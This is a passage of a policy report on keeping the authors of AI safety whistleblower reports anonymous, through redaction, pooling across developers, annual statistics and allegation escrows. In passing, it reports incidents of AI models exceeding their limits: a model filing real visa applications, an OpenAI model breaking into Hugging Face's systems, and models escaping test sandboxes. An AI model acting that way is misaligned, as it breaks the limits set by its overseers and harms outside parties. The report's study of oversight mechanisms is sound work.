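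| System | Dates and places | When too few people could be the author | What happens to the reporter's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Analyst removes what could identify someone, but alerts may name the place | Analyst decides case by case | NASA returns it with the strip |
| C3RS | Generalized or removed | Analyst decides case by case | NASA returns it with the strip |
| CHIRP | Staff remove what could identify the reporter | Reporter can refuse consent | CHIRP deletes it when the case closes |
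| CIRAS | Place only if enough staff work there | CIRAS doesn't forward the concern | CIRAS destroys it when the case closes |
| Patient safety organizations (list method) | Year and state, sometimes part of a postal code | No release if the organization knows of a way to identify the reporter | Removed before release |

A strict standard for removing identifying details has not been enough to make the health reports useful nationally. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) concluded in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that the program "has fallen short" in helping the country learn from patient safety reports. Six years earlier, HHS OIG had found that 31 of the 74 organizations could not contribute to the national database because they didn't use its standard format. That obstacle was unrelated to removing details, but it suggests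 that anyone who wants to combine reports from several AI developers should agree on a form before the first report arrives.

### What NASA's redacted pilot survey lost

The clearest evidence that generalizing can make safety data less useful comes from another NASA project, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Between 2001 and 2004, NASA surveyed airline pilots about how often they had experienced events such as bird strikes, and promised them confidentiality. When someone requested the answers under the Freedom of Information Act, NASA refused in order to protect the pilots. After the refusal drew publicity, NASA released edited versions of the answers at the end of 2007 and in September 2008. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) examined what an outside analyst could still do with them.

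In both versions, NASA gave only the year of each interview. The council considered this much too coarse, because an analyst could not see whether bird strikes rise in summer or whether a new procedure had reduced a problem within months. The years were also imprecise, because pilots described events from the previous 30 to 90 days, and those interviewed in January were partly describing the year before. With a 60-day recall period, about one sixth of the events reported for a year could have happened in the previous one.

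NASA also generalized the number of flights, which readers need to tell whether ten bird strikes happened in 50 flights or 500. The first release omitted this number, and the second gave it only in broad ranges. A separate file contained the exact numbers, but not enough information to calculate rates for groups such as domestic and international pilots. The council thought NASA could easily have published totals for such groups without endangering anyone's confidentiality.

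NASA handled unusual answers differently in its two releases. In the first, it removed events that appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of surveys and listed them separately. It also replaced exceptionally high numbers with the next closest value, which made events look rarer than they were. In the second, it restored the original numbers but split them into more than 100 files, each in its own random order, so that nobody could combine one pilot's answers. As a result, analysts could not distinguish a pilot who gave one implausible answer, perhaps through a typing error, from a careless one who gave ten and should probably be excluded. The council found many implausible values and could not resolve them.

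The council never saw the original answers, so it could not say how much detail NASA could have safely released. It concluded that NASA hadn't planned for publication and then rushed into redaction. If NASA had decided at the start which questions the data should answer, it could have kept the months and flight totals and generalized something else.

Losing numbers, as the survey did, matters less for a collection of written accounts. Charles Billings, who helped design ASRS, argued that such reports are useful for the detail in their narratives and that counting them yields much less. A collector who publishes only yearly totals loses both the narratives and the detailed numbers. California's Attorney General could have this problem with the yearly reports that SB 53 requires.

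### Conditions that AI developers lack

Connell estimated that ASRS had about 1.14 million potential reporters in 2017, although she counted everyone with a certificate, including people who no longer work in aviation. With 126,000 reports a year, that is about one report for every nine people. If AI employees reported at the same rate, the sixty people who worked on the release in the example would write about seven reports a year between them, and the first report in a batch of four would wait more than five months for the other three. Each reporter would therefore have far less cover than in aviation.

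Aviation events are also similar to one another. Thousands of crews fly the same approaches with the same charts, so an analyst can usually remove the details that identify a flight and still describe a hazard that many people could have reported. By contrast, a dangerous-capability test may happen once, for one model, with twelve people involved. For its survey of pilots, NASA treated an event as rare if fewer than about 26 of some 26,000 surveys mentioned it. By that standard, almost everything an AI safety report describes would be rare.

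The independent operator is easier to copy. Pilots didn't trust the FAA with reports of their mistakes, but they have sent millions to NASA. A legislature or a group of AI developers could give the same task to an outside body, as proposals for an AI equivalent of ASRS suggest. AI companies could also promise now not to punish people who report, as employers do in the railroad agreements, but that would protect a tester only as long as the company kept its promise.

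Even with all of this in place, most of these systems would be a poor match for the tester's report, because she alleges that a manager withheld a result from the executives. Connell's slides state that ASRS is not a whistleblowing or enforcement system, and CIRAS's *What is confidentiality and why is it important* also distinguishes its work from whistleblowing, which presumes wrongdoing. A chart publisher can correct an altitude without knowing which crew noticed the error, and nobody has to defend the old figure. But someone has to establish whether the manager withheld the result, as a nuclear regulator has to investigate an allegation about a power plant, and the manager has good reason to ask who was in the room.

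## Collecting reports from several AI developers in one place

When NASA's analysts delete the flight from a pilot's report, the report could have come from a crew at any airline with similar flights. A recipient of AI safety reports can try the same by collecting reports from several developers and passing them on without naming the company each one concerns. A report that fits 240 people at the tester's company might then also fit people at the other companies.

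The recipient can pool reports at intake, by having the staff of all the developers write to the same place, or at publication, by not naming the company in anything she passes on. Pooling at intake gives her more reports to batch and may let her notice the same failure at two companies, though she usually still learns the company from the text. Only pooling at publication increases the number of people who could have written a report. If a regulator collects reports from every developer in one inbox but then writes to one developer by name, that developer has to consider only its own staff.

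Pooling at intake shortens the wait for a batch. With five developers each supplying one report a month, the average wait for a batch of four falls from 1.5 months to about nine days. This helps the reporter only if the companies' names are left out of the batch, because otherwise her employer can ignore the reports about its competitors.

### Three designs

In the simplest arrangement, employees report to their own developer, whose compliance team removes the identifying details and forwards the result to a shared body. Airlines already supply most of NASA's aviation safety reports this way. Because the employer receives the original report, pooling can't hide the reporter from it. Pooling does hide the developer's identity from competitors and the public, which may protect the reporter indirectly, since a company that has not been embarrassed has less reason to look for someone to blame.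 The compliance team also chooses what to forward, and it could remove the allegation along with the identifying details. The shared body can compare reports and recommend changes, but the developers decide whether to make them.

Employees can also write directly to a regulator. The regulator's intake staff see the raw report and remove details before passing it to colleagues or other agencies. The developer sees nothing until the regulator acts. The regulator can demand documents from a company and fine it, but only if it names the company.

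An independent body without enforcement powers would work more like NASA. Its analysts would see the raw report, remove the details, and publish an account or warn the developers. It would never have to prove a case, so it could leave the company unnamed indefinitely. In the running example, it could warn all five developers that someone had left a failed test out of a release file. Four would check their files and find nothing. At the fifth, the warning might well go to the release manager, and the body couldn't force him to hand over the test log.

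| Design | Who sees the raw report | Who removes the details | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers forward reports to a shared body | The developer's compliance team | The same team | The developers |
| Employees write to a regulator | The regulator's intake staff | The same staff | The regulator, against a named company |
| Employees write to an independent body | The body's analysts | The same analysts | The developers, or a regulator that the body informs |

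### From 240 possible authors to 1,200

The most general version of the tester's report said that a model her company had released had failed one of its tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose an independent body publishes this with "an AI company" in place of "the company". If five developers each have 240 people with access to test results, the report has 1,200 possible authors. Someone who considers them all equally likely needs 10.2 bits of information to identify the tester, instead of 7.9. Pooling reports from five developers with equal numbers of possible authors adds 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) to any version of the report.

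Real developers differ in size. If the other four each give only 40 people access to test results, the total is 400. The tester's set then grows from 240 to 400, while the set for someone at one of the small developers grows from 40 to 400. Employees of small companies therefore gain most from pooling with a large one.

The totals also apply only if each company is equally likely to be the source. Suppose one developer has been in the news for careless testing, and readers think there is an 80 percent chance that the report is about that company and a 5 percent chance for each of the others. The effective set size then falls from 1,200 to about 520. Each of the 240 people at the suspected company has a 1 in 300 chance of being the author, only slightly lower than the 1 in 240 chance without pooling.

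The tester's employer is harder to confuse than the public, because it can check whether it released a model that had failed a test. If it did, it has to guess whether its competitors did too. Let q be the chance it gives each of the other four of having done the same. If staff at every such company are equally likely to report, the chance that the report concerns the employer's own model is

1 / (1 + 4q)

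If the employer is sure that all four competitors did the same, it should put the chance that the report is about itself at one in five. If it gives each competitor a one in four chance of having done so, it expects one other culprit and should be 50 percent sure that the report is about itself. Each of its 240 people then has a 1 in 480 chance of being the author. If it can't imagine anyone else doing such a thing, pooling achieves nothing. Pooling works best for failings that are common in the industry, because an employer will recognize a report of a scandal unique to it.

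An employer can only punish its own staff. If all it knows is that a report came from one of 1,200 people at five companies, there is a four in five chance that the writer works elsewhere. Pooling can therefore reduce suspicion that rewording does not. The tester who had objected in front of the release manager bore half of the suspicion, however general the text was. If the managers thought that four out of five such reports came from other companies, her share would fall to 10 percent. The release manager is unlikely to think this, because he remembers what he left out and who objected.

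### When readers can tell which company it is

Pooling protects reporters only if enough companies take part. If only two developers share a recipient, the innocent one knows the report is about the other. With five, each innocent developer can still rule itself out, and people who move between the companies or talk at conferences can combine what they know to narrow down the rest. The pool of advanced developers is small. The copy of California's SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few companies are likely to meet both conditions.

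A report's wording can also reveal the company. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model is dangerous and, with each major release, a summary of the test results, so the public can look up who uses which test. If only one developer's framework mentions a test with 40 tasks and a limit of 10, the phrase "24 of 40 tasks" would identify that developer. An in-house name for a danger level, a piece of software or a team might do the same. The published summary must also include the release date. If only one company released a model in the middle of March, mentioning the middle of March in a pooled report narrows the set to 240 again.

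Sometimes the event is already public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and, over two periods of testing, filed 20 incomplete visa applications. If an employee now reported more about "a model that sent forms to a real government website", readers would know which company it was.

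A general description of an incident can fit several companies even when the details fit only one. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* notes that an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported models escaping from supposedly isolated test environments in 2026. A report that a model escaped during a test therefore fits at least four companies, but mentioning what the model attacked can narrow it to one.

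A regulator that writes to one developer about a pooled report gives up the protection of pooling. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These incidents were public, so the letters didn't point to an informant. If the Commission had written to one developer because of the tester's report, the number of people who could have made the report would have fallen from 1,200 to 240, or to 60 if the letter had mentioned the release file. It could have kept the pool intact by sending the same questions to all five developers, but it would then have had five sets of answers to check.

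### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission runs the closest existing example of pooled intake for AI staff. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can report suspected breaches in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish, and exchange messages with the Office through a secure inbox. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case, and reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

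Three dedicated staff members receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing tool, and the Office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers, commented on drafts of the tool's policies, so its praise for the tool isn't independent. It also says it can't verify the protections in practice.

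The tool's users had weak legal protection for the first eight months. The EU's whistleblowing directive, which forbids retaliation, did not automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026, and Pingen describes confidentiality as the main safeguard before then. Some reporters could already rely on the directive if the same conduct also broke other rules it covered, such as those on product safety or privacy. The directive now applies to all AI Act breaches, although artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, warns that some member states may be late in applying it. To be protected, a reporter needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and may show a violation.

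The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on the same day. It can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers made reports more useful and retaliation riskier for employers, but they also gave the Office more occasions to write to a developer by name.

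Employees in the United States can use the tool too, but AIWI says that the directive's protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not reports to a European office. AIWI suggests that some Americans may qualify for the US securities regulator's protection if their company misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure and a lawyer. Most staff at American developers therefore have little protection beyond the secrecy of the inbox, and rely more on the three people who read it than on the directive.

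A reporter also has to choose the right form. The AI Office's separate tool for complaints from the public requires a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. It also excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, the kind a tester at such a company would most likely make. A third route, for companies that build products on another firm's model, requires a signed form, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

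There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool. The European Commission's page *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives none, and neither does the coverage of the tool's launch. Without a count, nobody outside the AI Office can estimate how long a batch would take to fill, or whether a letter to a developer is likely to have been prompted by a report.

### California's channels and yearly reports

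SB 53 also gives California a regulator-run channel. The employees it protects can report to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and they can use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. Because the law covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, a developer that learns "a covered employee" has reported something already knows which part of its staff to look at.

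The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a developer can't obtain one with a records request. But the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't include the risk of revealing who made the report. A cautious Attorney General would remove details before passing a report on, but SB 53 doesn't require it at that point.

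From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish yearly statistics on what employees disclosed, leaving out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. Cal OES must produce a similar report on critical safety incidents. The first reports are not yet due, and neither office has published one.

Under the final law, Cal OES and the Attorney General publish separate reports, and a developer could compare them to learn that an employee had reported an incident. Suppose Cal OES lists no incident in which a model deceived its developer, but the Attorney General lists one employee report of such an incident. A developer that kept its incident quiet then knows that one of its own employees told the state. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have avoided this risk by having the Attorney General publish one summary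 of all incident and whistleblower reports. The rule for Cal OES also lacks the explicit clause on employee confidentiality, although employees can send reports there through the public form.

### Small numbers in annual statistics

Statistical offices have a standard way to deal with such cases, called small-number suppression. They withhold any count below a minimum, often five or ten, because a very small number can point to particular people. Suppose the Attorney General received 30 employee reports in a year and wanted to publish them by subject, with a minimum of five:

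| Subject | Reports received | Small count withheld | Two subjects merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer broke its own safety rules | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Danger to the public | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misleading statements about risk | 6 | 6 | 7 (with unreported incidents) |
| Incident not reported to the state | 1 | withheld | merged |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If she published the single report of an unreported incident, the developer that had hidden the incident would learn that somebody had told her. If she withheld only that number, a reader could subtract the other three from the total and get 1. She has to either withhold a second number, so that the reader learns only that the two add up to seven, or merge the two subjects and publish the seven. A merged table is easier to read, but the legislature no longer learns from it that a developer may have hidden an incident, which was perhaps the most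 important fact in the table.

A more detailed table quickly becomes useless. If the Attorney General divided the same 30 reports among five developers and four subjects, the 20 cells would average 1.5 reports each, and she would have to withhold nearly all of them. She can break the reports down by subject or by company, but probably not both. If the year's total were three, a strict minimum of five would reduce her whole report to "fewer than five".

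SB 53 sets no minimum number of reports, so the Attorney General will have to choose one. The number of reports is only a rough guide to how many people could have written them. One report on a subject that 1,200 people knew about exposes its author much less than five reports on a subject known to the same three testers. And if one employee sent all five, meeting the minimum doesn't protect that person. An office that has read the reports can check for these problems, which a fixed rule would miss.

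Cal OES's first statistics may contain few incidents or none. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of the best-known incidents of the year, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### Proposals for a shared body

AI developers' employees don't yet have an equivalent of NASA's system, and they don't seem to have any reporting channel that several developers share. The proposals resemble such a system in different ways, but most concern what companies report about themselves.

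The most developed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) put out for comment in August. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organizations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, SAFE would collect information about AI security incidents, share it with the organizations affected, look for common causes and publish recommendations. Members would have to meet reporting deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours. Under this forwarding design, an employee would still have to report to her own company, which would decide what to send.

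Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported himself to NASA after clipping restricted airspace, compares SAFE with NASA's reporting system for pilots in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He considers the analogy sound but notes that SAFE has no counterpart to NASA, a public body that neither regulates nor competes with the people who report to it. Governments would take part in SAFE only as observers. He proposes that reports stay confidential while lessons become public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions, and that the company involved should not be the sole judge of what is safe to publish. A reader replied that pilots file reports because they gain limited immunity, and that lawmakers were unlikely to offer AI companies the same after a summer of escaped models. Accascina agreed but said SAFE would at least give the industry a common record.

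GovAI, a research institute, is more hopeful about immunity and recommends pilot schemes that give developers a legal safe harbour for candid, early reporting. It also wants mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and a duty to share the lessons across the industry. More reports of near misses would make pooling more effective, because an employee can describe a failure that several companies have admitted to without identifying her own.

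Other plans serve different purposes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a joint safety body by early 2027, mainly to set benchmarks for their safety commitments, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Hoefer reports that a White House task force is designing a process for companies to tell federal officials about breaches and other incidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which looks to aviation and nuclear energy for lessons, says that the field is still in the early stages of building such mechanisms. It warns against confusing information sharing between companies with incident reporting, since a channel built for one may serve the other badly. A form for companies to report their own incidents may likewise serve staff badly, because it has no place for an employee who thinks the company is hiding an incident.

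Two proposals do address individual reporters. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, recommended a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers in California, with set procedures for receiving and sharing what they disclose. They argued that companies would benefit too, since a dedicated office is less likely to leak trade secrets. The Federation of American Scientists asked where a whistleblower would go without a national hub for AI incidents. It proposed a voluntary one, probably run by the standards agency NIST and modelled partly on the FAA's reporting system.

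A reporter's legal protection depends partly on who runs the hub. NIST is a federal agency, so a report to a hub it ran would presumably count as a report to "a federal authority", which SB 53 already protects if the employee and the subject qualify. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include private bodies such as SAFE. Federal law offers little more at present. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) were still urging Congress in August to widen the bills before it. They note that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many AI risks aren't illegal.

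Common Dreams, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies. The company named neither the organization nor the information, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers were reporting a safety concern. But an employee considering writing to an independent body will see that the company treated disclosure to an outside safety group as grounds for dismissal. Before such a body invites reports, it needs a law that protects people who write to it, or at least a promise like the railroads'.

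## Holding a report until another one matches it

A tester who knows of a safe recipient may still not want to be the only person who reports to it. She can put her report in escrow, where someone holds it sealed until a second person reports the same organization on the same subject. If no one does, the report stays unread. A batch, by contrast, can be opened when unrelated reports arrive.

### Ayres and Unkovic's information escrows

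Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed holding complaints this way for students harassed by a professor. A student who complains alone risks retaliation and disbelief, and she usually doesn't know whether there are other victims, so each victim waits for somebody else to go first. An escrow agent keeps her complaint confidential and passes it on only when another student accuses the same professor. When a student files, she doesn't know whether her complaint is the first or the one that causes both to be passed on.

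Similar escrows already existed for other purposes, with uneven results. In 2004, 773 people at Yale secretly entered 5,143 names of people they wanted to date, and the system found 856 couples. Nebraska let parties to lawsuits deposit settlement offers in the same way. They deposited 252 offers and settled one case.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where a professor might harass up to four students. They assumed that 10 percent of victims would complain openly without an escrow, and that with one, 15 percent of the silent victims would deposit a complaint and 5 percent of the open complainants would switch to a deposit. The escrow raised a harassing professor's chance of being investigated from 27.3 to 31.2 percent, but nearly 75 percent of the deposits were never matched. When the escrow agent waited for three complaints instead of two, 97.1 percent were never matched.

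The result depends on the percentages, which were guesses that Ayres and Unkovic collected informally from professors and students. When they assumed that 70 percent of victims would complain openly, the escrow slightly lowered the chance of an investigation, because some complaints the university would otherwise have received stayed sealed. An escrow is therefore most useful where people rarely speak up. Ayres and Unkovic also wanted depositors to keep the right to complain openly at any time.

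### Callisto

Callisto, a US nonprofit, built such an escrow for reports of sexual assault on college campuses. The paper *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which each user enters her account of the assault and something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or a social media address. Her browser encrypts the account before sending it.

The decryption key is the height at which a random line on a graph crosses the vertical axis. Each entry about the same perpetrator contributes one point on that line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single entry reveals nothing about the key. Two entries give two points, which determine the line and therefore the key.

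After a match, only outside lawyers can read the entries. Callisto's staff never hold a key, so a court can't order them to decrypt anything, and attorney-client privilege protects what the lawyers read. Each lawyer contacts one user and helps her decide what to do.

In a survey of more than 200 survivors, most told Callisto that reporting was not worth it unless they knew they were not the only victim. Arun, Kate and colleagues report in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) that Callisto was in use at 13 universities, where survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report as those who did not. Survivors who visit the site may already be more inclined to report, so the comparison probably exaggerates its effect. The current version, Callisto Vault, is open to anyone with an active US college email address, according to Culture of Respect's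 *Callisto Vault*.

An escrow is unusually well suited to reports of sexual assault. Rajan and colleagues estimate that repeat perpetrators commit 90 percent of college assaults, so there is often a second victim, and a phone number identifies the same man in both reports. AI safety reports may be harder to match, because a release manager may leave out a test result only once, and two witnesses may describe the omission in different words.

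### Escrows that no single organization can open

People who distrust the operator of an escrow won't use it, and a powerful person might pressure the operator into opening a report early. Arun and colleagues therefore divide each report and its author's identity among several independent organizations, so that no group of fewer than half of them can read either.

Each reporter also chooses how many matching reports there must be before hers opens. Suppose three people accuse the same employer and choose two, three and five. Nothing opens. The third report stays sealed because it needs five, which leaves too few to open the second, and the first then has no match. If a fourth person joins and chooses three, the reports with thresholds of two, three and three open together, and the one with a threshold of five stays sealed. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing her employer might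 want a threshold of 50 or even 5,000. In the running example, only twelve people ran the failed test, so if a tester chose 50, her report would stay sealed unless people outside her team reported too.

An accused person can file a false report against himself to find out whether a genuine one exists. Arun and colleagues consider every allegation escrow vulnerable to this. They deter it mainly by verifying everyone's identity in advance and giving the receiving authority all the names when reports match. They also compare only reports that are waiting for the same number of further matches. Otherwise, someone could file a false report with a threshold of 500, compromise one of the organizations to see what it matched, and never risk having his name revealed.

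Two smaller measures make it harder to identify a reporter from timing. Employees can register when they join the company, before they have anything to report, and the organizations file meaningless reports at random times. But after a match, the authority also receives the names of the genuine reporters, which a tester may not accept. *Cryptography for #MeToo* introduced a related protocol, WhoToo, which also keeps the accused person's identity confidential and makes false accusations traceable. Arun and colleagues tested a prototype of their own system and noted that WhoToo had no implementation.

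### The protocol that Harvard built with Psst

The nonprofit Psst gives free legal help to whistleblowers in technology companies and government, and it runs an online deposit box called the Safe. In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on tools that would match deposits automatically. Nora Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes the resulting Rendezvous Protocol.

The tester's device encrypts her report so that only the intended recipient, such as a lawyer at Psst, can decrypt it. It then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organizations. She adds a tag with the company's name and the subject, such as "AI safety", and proof that she works there.

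The servers hold the fragments until a set number of reports have the same tag. The recipient chooses this number, which can be two or more. Each server then sends its fragments to the recipient, whose device reassembles the reports and decrypts them. The device doesn't need every fragment, so one faulty or dishonest server can't block the process. Someone who broke into several servers would obtain only encrypted text. But the recipient and enough of the servers could cooperate to open a single report.

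The lab built several tools that let an employee prove where she works without revealing the purpose to her employer. One generates a shopping list, which she emails from her work address to her private one. The company's mail server automatically signs the email, and the signature shows that the sender has an account there. The method is public, so a suspicious employer could search its outgoing mail for odd shopping lists. Another tool records that a site such as LinkedIn has already verified the employee's work address, without revealing her name. It also works for former employees.

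Trapp calls both the employment checks and the matching protocol prototypes. The Safe that Psst opened in January 2025 is simpler. According to TIME, depositors choose their industry, employer and subject from drop-down lists, and Psst's lawyers look for matches themselves. If two depositors match and both agree, Psst puts them in touch. A lawyer holds the decryption key, so somebody could sue Psst to get it.

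Psst planned to have a language model do the matching, so that no lawyer would read an unmatched deposit. Jones (2025) reported in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that staff were still matching deposits by hand in August 2025. Psst's *Whistleblower Support Directory*, the page where people make deposits, asks them a few questions so that the legal team knows whether to decrypt. AIWI's *Psst.org* also describes the legal team as the only people who can decrypt a request. By these accounts, a deposit in the Safe stays sealed because the lawyers choose not to open it, whereas in the Harvard design they couldn't open it alone.

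Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through the Safe, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Co-founder Jennifer Gibson said at least one employee had matched with a colleague. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, so few must have chosen to wait for a match, and one match is little evidence of how well matching works. Gibson said Psst needed to make the feature better known and hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year.

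### How often twelve testers would match

Suppose each of the twelve testers deposits a report about the missing result with probability p, independently of the others, and the escrow opens at two. A tester who has made a deposit finds a match if at least one of the other eleven does the same. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)¹¹

With p at 10 percent, this gives 69 percent. The last two columns of the table give results for the whole group, before anyone knows who will make a deposit.

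| Chance that each tester deposits | A depositor's chance of a match | The same if three reports must match | Exactly one tester deposits, and the report stays sealed | At least two deposit, and the reports open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| 5% | 43% | 10% | 34% | 12% |
| 10% | 69% | 30% | 38% | 34% |
| 20% | 91% | 68% | 21% | 73% |

If each tester has a 10 percent chance of being willing to report, at least one is willing in 72 percent of cases. The escrow opens in slightly fewer than half of these, and in the rest a single report stays sealed. Nothing is lost if the lone depositor would otherwise have kept quiet, but the escrow has prevented a report if she would have written to a regulator.

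A match is much more likely in a larger group. Ayres and Unkovic's guesses imply that 14 percent of victims make a deposit. At that rate, a depositor has a 36 percent chance of a match in a group of four victims and an 81 percent chance in a group of twelve testers.

Testers probably don't decide independently. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they find the omission serious. If they do, each has a 20 percent chance of making a deposit, and otherwise nobody makes one. Each tester's average chance of making a deposit is still 10 percent, but one who does now has a 91 percent chance of a match, because her alarm is a sign that others are alarmed too. The chance that the escrow opens hardly changes and is now 36 percent.

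The table also assumes that everyone has unlimited time, but harm can continue during the wait, as it can with batching. So when the tester makes the deposit, she should decide how long she will wait before she talks to a lawyer or reports alone. If she is the only person who knows, as might happen if she overheard a private conversation, she has no reason to use an escrow.

### What a second report adds

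Two matching reports are more convincing than one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a result is missing from a release file, and that a report of the omission is ten times as likely if the result is missing as if it is not. One report raises her estimate to 71 percent, and a second, independent report raises it to 96 percent.

The second report adds this much only if its author found out for herself. If both testers heard the story from the same colleague, the auditor should stay near 71 percent. Because the first report is sealed, the second tester can't have copied it, but the two may have talked to each other. Ayres and Unkovic concede that collusion may be a greater risk in an escrow than with public complaints. The recipient can ask each reporter separately how she knows.

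An escrow also lets the tester write down everything while she remembers it, including details that would identify her, because nobody reads the report before a match. After a match, she and the recipient can agree on a more general version for the developer. However, the accused may lose evidence while the report is held. Ayres and Unkovic worry that an accused professor will have to answer a well-preserved complaint from memory. Similarly, the developer may have deleted the test logs by the time the reports are opened, which would make the accusation harder to prove or refute.

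### What a match tells the employer

A match can make each reporter easier to suspect. If the developer learns that one of the twelve testers reported the missing result, each tester has a 1 in 12 chance of being the reporter. If it learns that two did, the chance rises to 1 in 6, although the developer has only a 1 in 66 chance of guessing both correctly.

In a very small group, waiting for a matching report can cancel out the protection of having more than one reporter. Suppose three testers were at a meeting, and two reports match on what the release manager said there. Two of the three testers must have reported it, so each is 67 percent likely to be a reporter, and an employer that punished all three would be wrong about only one.

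Gibson told TIME that one benefit of representing several former Microsoft employees together was that the company couldn't immediately identify the source or go after one individual. This works best when many people share the knowledge. The recipient can also keep the second report to herself and send the developer one account that could have come from any of the sixty people who worked on the release. But if the developer knows that she acts only on matching reports, it will assume she received two.

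If the recipient acts as soon as two reports match, she also reveals roughly when the second tester deposited a report. Matched reports should therefore wait for a regular release date, as batched reports do.

### False matches and false deposits

According to the Applied Social Media Lab, two reports match in the Harvard protocol if they name the same company and have the same subject tag. With a tag as broad as "AI safety", the tester's report could match one about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. If an average of two unrelated reports with that tag come from her company each year, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one will arrive in the year after hers, and her report would then open without anyone having confirmed it.

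Ayres and Unkovic described the same difficulty at a university, where one student might accuse a professor of demanding sexual favours and another might complain about his jokes in lectures. If the agent passed on both complaints, the first student would in effect be alone in her accusation, which she had tried to avoid.

Narrower tags cause the opposite error. Suppose the form offers both "AI safety" and "fraud", and 60 percent of the testers would file the missing result under the first and 40 percent under the second. At a 10 percent deposit rate, a depositor's chance of a match falls from 69 to 44 percent because some of her colleagues chose the other tag. The form could instead ask for facts that two witnesses would state the same way, such as which release the report concerns.

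The release manager could also make a false deposit. He can choose the same company and tag as the tester, and he can prove employment because he works there. If a genuine report is waiting, his deposit opens it. He can't read it, but if the recipient tells him that a colleague has the same concern, he knows that somebody has reported him. If she offers to introduce the two, he might learn who it was. Raising the threshold to three helps only if he can't make two deposits. Trapp describes another employment check, which shows only that somebody was recently on the company's network, so one person could probably pass it twice.

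Arun and colleagues would deter him by revealing his name to the authority, but this would reveal the tester's name as well. To avoid this, a recipient can question each depositor separately and check the details before telling either of them that there is a match.

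## Investigating a generalized report without exposing its author

An auditor who investigates a report has to ask the developer questions, and these can reveal details that the general version leaves out, as a request for the log of the crashed run would. To avoid this, the auditor can agree on the wording of her questions with the reporter before contacting the developer, and investigate during an audit that was due anyway. She can also request more records than the report concerns and interview everyone in a role instead of only the few people who know something.

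The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has described in unusual detail how its staff investigate safety concerns without naming the people who raised them. It calls such a concern an allegation and the person who raises it an alleger. Unlike NASA, the NRC investigates whether a report is true and can punish the company if it is.

### How the NRC protects a reporter's name

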